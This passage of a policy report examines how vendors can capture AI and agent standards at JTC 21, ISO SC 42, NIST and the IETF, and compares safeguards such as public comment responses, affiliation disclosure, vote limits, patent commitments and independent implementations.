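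A separate EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 individual experts, an average of roughly €7,800. That is enough for travel but not for a year's work.

The funding has clearly helped the four organisations attend meetings and take some leading positions. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to the quality standard from the beginning. Outsiders can't tell which clauses ANEC changed, because the working drafts and minutes are confidential. The four organisations also have no vote, so a national committee full of companies can still oppose what they achieve in a working group.

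### The balance in ISO's committee

ISO's AI committee, SC 42, is probably less balanced than JTC 21, but the evidence is thin. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find were from a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. People who attended both committees said the ISO committee consisted almost entirely of large technology companies. The four organisations the EU funds have no automatic right to attend.

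The difference in membership had at least one practical effect. A Microsoft employee edited SC 42's ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and US companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt it for the AI Act. But the standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the ISO definition could have weighed harm to the public against its own profit. According to an expert who sat on both committees, nobody had challenged the definition at ISO.

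The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, so JTC 21 wrote a new quality standard instead. The dispute delayed work on the new standard by more than a year. Among the AI Act's standards, this is the clearest case of anyone blocking a text that large vendors wanted. The Commission could block it because it controlled legal approval and could check the text against a statute. NIST controls approval of its own guidelines, but no statute specifies what an agent's credentials must achieve.

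### Answering every comment in public

If a standards body publishes each comment with its answer, it can't quietly adopt a vendor's request or drop a critic's warning. NIST adopted this rule for cryptography as part of its response to the controversy over Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that probably had a back door. Its advisory committee had also recommended that NIST employ more cryptographers. The committee thought NIST could keep taking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it.

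An early sign of change came in late 2013. NIST had planned to lower a security setting in SHA-3, a new standard for computing digital fingerprints of data, to make it faster, but restored the original setting after cryptographers objected publicly. NIST's 2016 procedure then made such exchanges routine and committed the agency to reviewing its cryptographic standards regularly.

The procedure covers comments on drafts but not everything that people tell NIST in meetings, which is an important gap. In 2022 Daniel J. Bernstein, a contestant in NIST's post-quantum contest, sued for records of the agency's dealings with the NSA during the contest. Contestants, including those who lose, should be able to find out who advised the judges without going to court.

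Answering comments takes time. NIST's latest guidelines on digital identity, which inform its work on agents, went through two public drafts and about 6,000 individual comments in nearly four years, though much of that time would have gone into research and writing anyway. JTC 21 is trying to limit the delay. Anyone in a member country can comment on its drafts, but the committee has set strict deadlines for settling the comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Short deadlines favour a standard's sponsor, as they did with Office Open XML.

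### Naming employers and funders

The IETF prints authors' employers on their drafts, so readers can at least see when three supporters of a proposal work for the same company. Shared employers are harder to spot in JTC 21. Speakers in its meetings give their name and country, its members' list shows only the national body that appointed each expert, and under its code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's affiliation.

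In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the European Commission's expert groups, which include publishing members' affiliations. The Commission replied that those rules also require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude every company that sells AI and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

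That is a good reason not to exclude vendors, but it isn't a reason against disclosure, because engineers can name their employers and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission cited privacy, copyright and the standards bodies' business model. Copyright might justify withholding drafts, but it hardly applies to a list of employers.

EU courts have required the release of finished standards that have legal effect. The European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the courts haven't decided whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. In the decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration but still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies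 for more openness.

Disclosure of funders is rarer. The US Supreme Court requires outside groups that file briefs in its cases to say whether a party to the case helped write the brief and whether anyone other than the group and its members paid for it. The disclosure takes one footnote. But it covers only money meant for that brief, so a similar rule at NIST would not have revealed Apple's general support for ACT. A useful rule would also have to require groups to name their largest funders.

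### Limiting one company's votes

A limit on votes stops a company from winning by sending more people. A2A's steering committee gives each of its eight companies one seat. The rules for US national standards generally bar any single interest group, such as manufacturers, from holding a majority on the committee that approves a standard, or more than a third of the seats if the standard concerns safety. The IETF doesn't vote on its standards, but it limits each employer to two of the ten voting members on the committee that selects its leaders.

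These limits work against a company voting more than once, but much less well against its allies voting with it. Sweden's standards institute could annul its vote on Office Open XML because one company had voted twice, but the rule against double voting didn't stop Microsoft's partners from joining just before the vote.

JTC 21 has a similar problem across borders, because each country votes separately and a multinational can join several national committees. Limiting how many committees one company may join would help, but the company could hire consultants to fill the other seats, so a limit on votes works only if consultants disclose their clients. The limit would take almost no time to apply, apart from arguments over which companies count as one.

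### Patent commitments

A vendor can also control a standard by owning a patent that everyone needs in order to follow it. Standards bodies mainly deal with this by requiring participants either to disclose relevant patents or to license them on set terms. NIST required licensing for AES, and since 2004 W3C, the web standards body, has generally required companies in its working groups to license essential patents for free.

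Disclosure alone is a weaker safeguard, as the case of the memory chip company Rambus shows. In the 1990s, Rambus attended meetings of JEDEC, the body that wrote standards for computer memory, while pursuing patents on technology that the standards came to use. It later demanded royalties from manufacturers. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled against Rambus in 2006, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2008, partly because the regulator hadn't shown that JEDEC would otherwise have chosen a different design. Rambus agreed with the European Commission to cap its royalties in 2009, after manufacturers had been building memory to the standards for years.

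The IETF requires participants to disclose patents they know about, but it doesn't oblige them to grant free licences. If a patent holder doesn't offer one, a working group can choose another design. This works best before companies have built products. Asking for a licensing commitment takes little time when everyone agrees, but NIST's negotiations over Kyber lasted for months.

### Requiring independent implementations

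The best test of whether one vendor controls a standard is whether someone else can build a working product from the text alone. W3C groups normally have to show that this is possible before final approval, usually with two independent implementations of each feature.

The rule requiring independent implementations stopped a proposal called Web SQL Database, which let web pages store data in the browser. Apple, Google and Opera had all built it into their browsers, but all three used the same free database program, SQLite, and the draft relied on how that program behaved. The working group ended its work on the proposal in November 2010 because no independent implementation existed. Without the rule, SQLite's quirks could have become a web standard. The drawback was a long delay, since W3C didn't give final approval to the replacement, IndexedDB, until 2015.

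The IETF asks for at least two independent implementations only at its highest level, Internet Standard, which most specifications never reach. OAuth 2.0 and TLS 1.3 both spread widely as "proposed standards", the first level, which normally requires no implementation.

For agent protocols, the main difficulty would be deciding which implementations count as independent. Two companies that use the same free library do not have independent implementations, just as the browser makers that used SQLite did not. AI coding tools have made a second implementation much easier to produce, but two programs written by the same model may misread the standard in the same way. A fair test would use different teams and different models, none with access to the sponsor's code.

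### Paying outside reviewers

People who are paid to review a standard can do so without a vendor's backing. The EU has long paid consultants to check draft standards against the law. The contractor was Ernst & Young, which also works for companies in the industry and has staff on JTC 21. After Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that Ernst & Young would not assess the AI standards.

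The European Commission is using its own staff instead of outside consultants. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft. They used a checklist to assess, for example, whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether another tester could reproduce the result. They found problems with the drafts' scope and level of detail. According to the Commission, attending throughout helps it catch problems that its consultants often found only after a standard was finished.

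NIST's outside review of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG came eight years after NIST published it. Reviewers therefore need to start early. They also need to have no clients who sell products under the standard. A few weeks of review per draft would be a modest delay. Finding qualified reviewers may be harder, since many now work for AI companies.

### Setting a date for revision

A fixed review date limits how long a vendor can benefit from an early success. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and NIST reviews its cryptographic standards on a similar cycle. A review can still end in renewal, as it repeatedly did for DES.

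A withdrawal date is a stronger safeguard. Triple DES encrypts data by applying DES three times. In 2019 NIST told federal agencies that they could not use it for encryption after 2023. Vendors had more than four years to replace it, and NIST kept to the date. NIST has been slower with SHA-1, an older method of computing digital fingerprints. Researchers published a serious attack on it in 2005 and produced two different files with the same fingerprint in 2017. NIST set the end of 2030 as the deadline for removing SHA-1 completely, though it restricted its use in signatures much earlier. Old products evidently make a standard hard to withdraw even when no vendor is defending the design.

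A revision date causes no delay at first, but it later requires staff to review a document they might have preferred to leave alone.

### What NIST and the IETF have now

The table covers what NIST's and the IETF's rules or plans provide for agent standards. Either body may do more in a particular case, and the estimates in the last column are rough.

| Safeguard | NIST's agent work | IETF's agent groups | Cost in time |
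|---|---|---|---|
| Public answers to every comment | Not required; NIST has published summaries | Groups must address objections, mostly on public mailing lists | Weeks or months per draft |
| Disclosure of employer and funder | Respondents usually name their organisation; no rule on funders | Drafts list employers; no rule on consultants' clients | Almost none |
| Limits on votes per company | No votes | No votes on standards; a limit in choosing leaders | Almost none |
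| Patent commitments | Drafts usually ask about essential patents | Participants must disclose patents they know of; free licences optional | Little, unless a holder refuses |
| Independent implementations | NCCoE plans a demonstration, but approval doesn't depend on it | Not required at the first level | Months, sometimes years |
| Paid outside reviewers | Not required | Volunteers review drafts | Weeks per draft |
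| Fixed dates for revision | Not required | Drafts expire after six months; finished standards don't | None at first |

The IETF has more of these safeguards than NIST, mainly because its discussions are public. NIST could easily copy several of them. For instance, it could add a box to a form asking respondents to name their main funders.

### Does heavier procedure drive work away?

Vendors can argue that a standards body that asks too much of them will lose the work to a private consortium with easier rules. The history of HTML, the language of web pages, partly supports this. In 2004, participants in a W3C workshop voted down a proposal from Mozilla and Opera to extend HTML. The two companies and Apple then set up their own group, and in 2019 W3C agreed to let it maintain the standard. But they left because W3C wanted a different design, and its rules played little part in their decision.

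In 2015 the IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, tightened its patent rules, partly by restricting when a patent holder could seek to block sales of a product. Several large patent holders, including Qualcomm and Nokia, refused to promise licences on the new terms, and the IEEE softened the rules in 2022. The tougher rules caused years of conflict, but companies kept developing new versions of Wi-Fi at the IEEE throughout the dispute.

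Speed is the better argument for consortia. About 41 months passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the day one of them took legal effect. MCP went from publication to a foundation backed by most of the leading AI developers in 13 months, and its maintainers replaced its first access control design within three months. If a formal body had taken three years to make the same change, users would have had the weaker design for those three years.

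Safeguards don't explain all of that difference. The argument over a text that vendors had promoted delayed JTC 21 by more than a year. MCP and A2A began inside companies before any formal body had offered to write an agent protocol, so heavy procedure can't be why they began outside one. W3C, which has some of the strictest rules on patents and implementations, is itself a membership consortium.

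Vendors also return to formal bodies when they need something a consortium can't give. Microsoft went to ISO because governments wanted an approved format, and companies send people to JTC 21 because its standards offer legal protection. Anthropic asked NIST to recognise the foundation that hosts MCP. A body whose approval is valuable can therefore ask for disclosure, free patent licences and a second implementation without losing many participants. NIST has less to offer while its agent guidance is voluntary, but it will gain bargaining power if federal buyers start to require that guidance.
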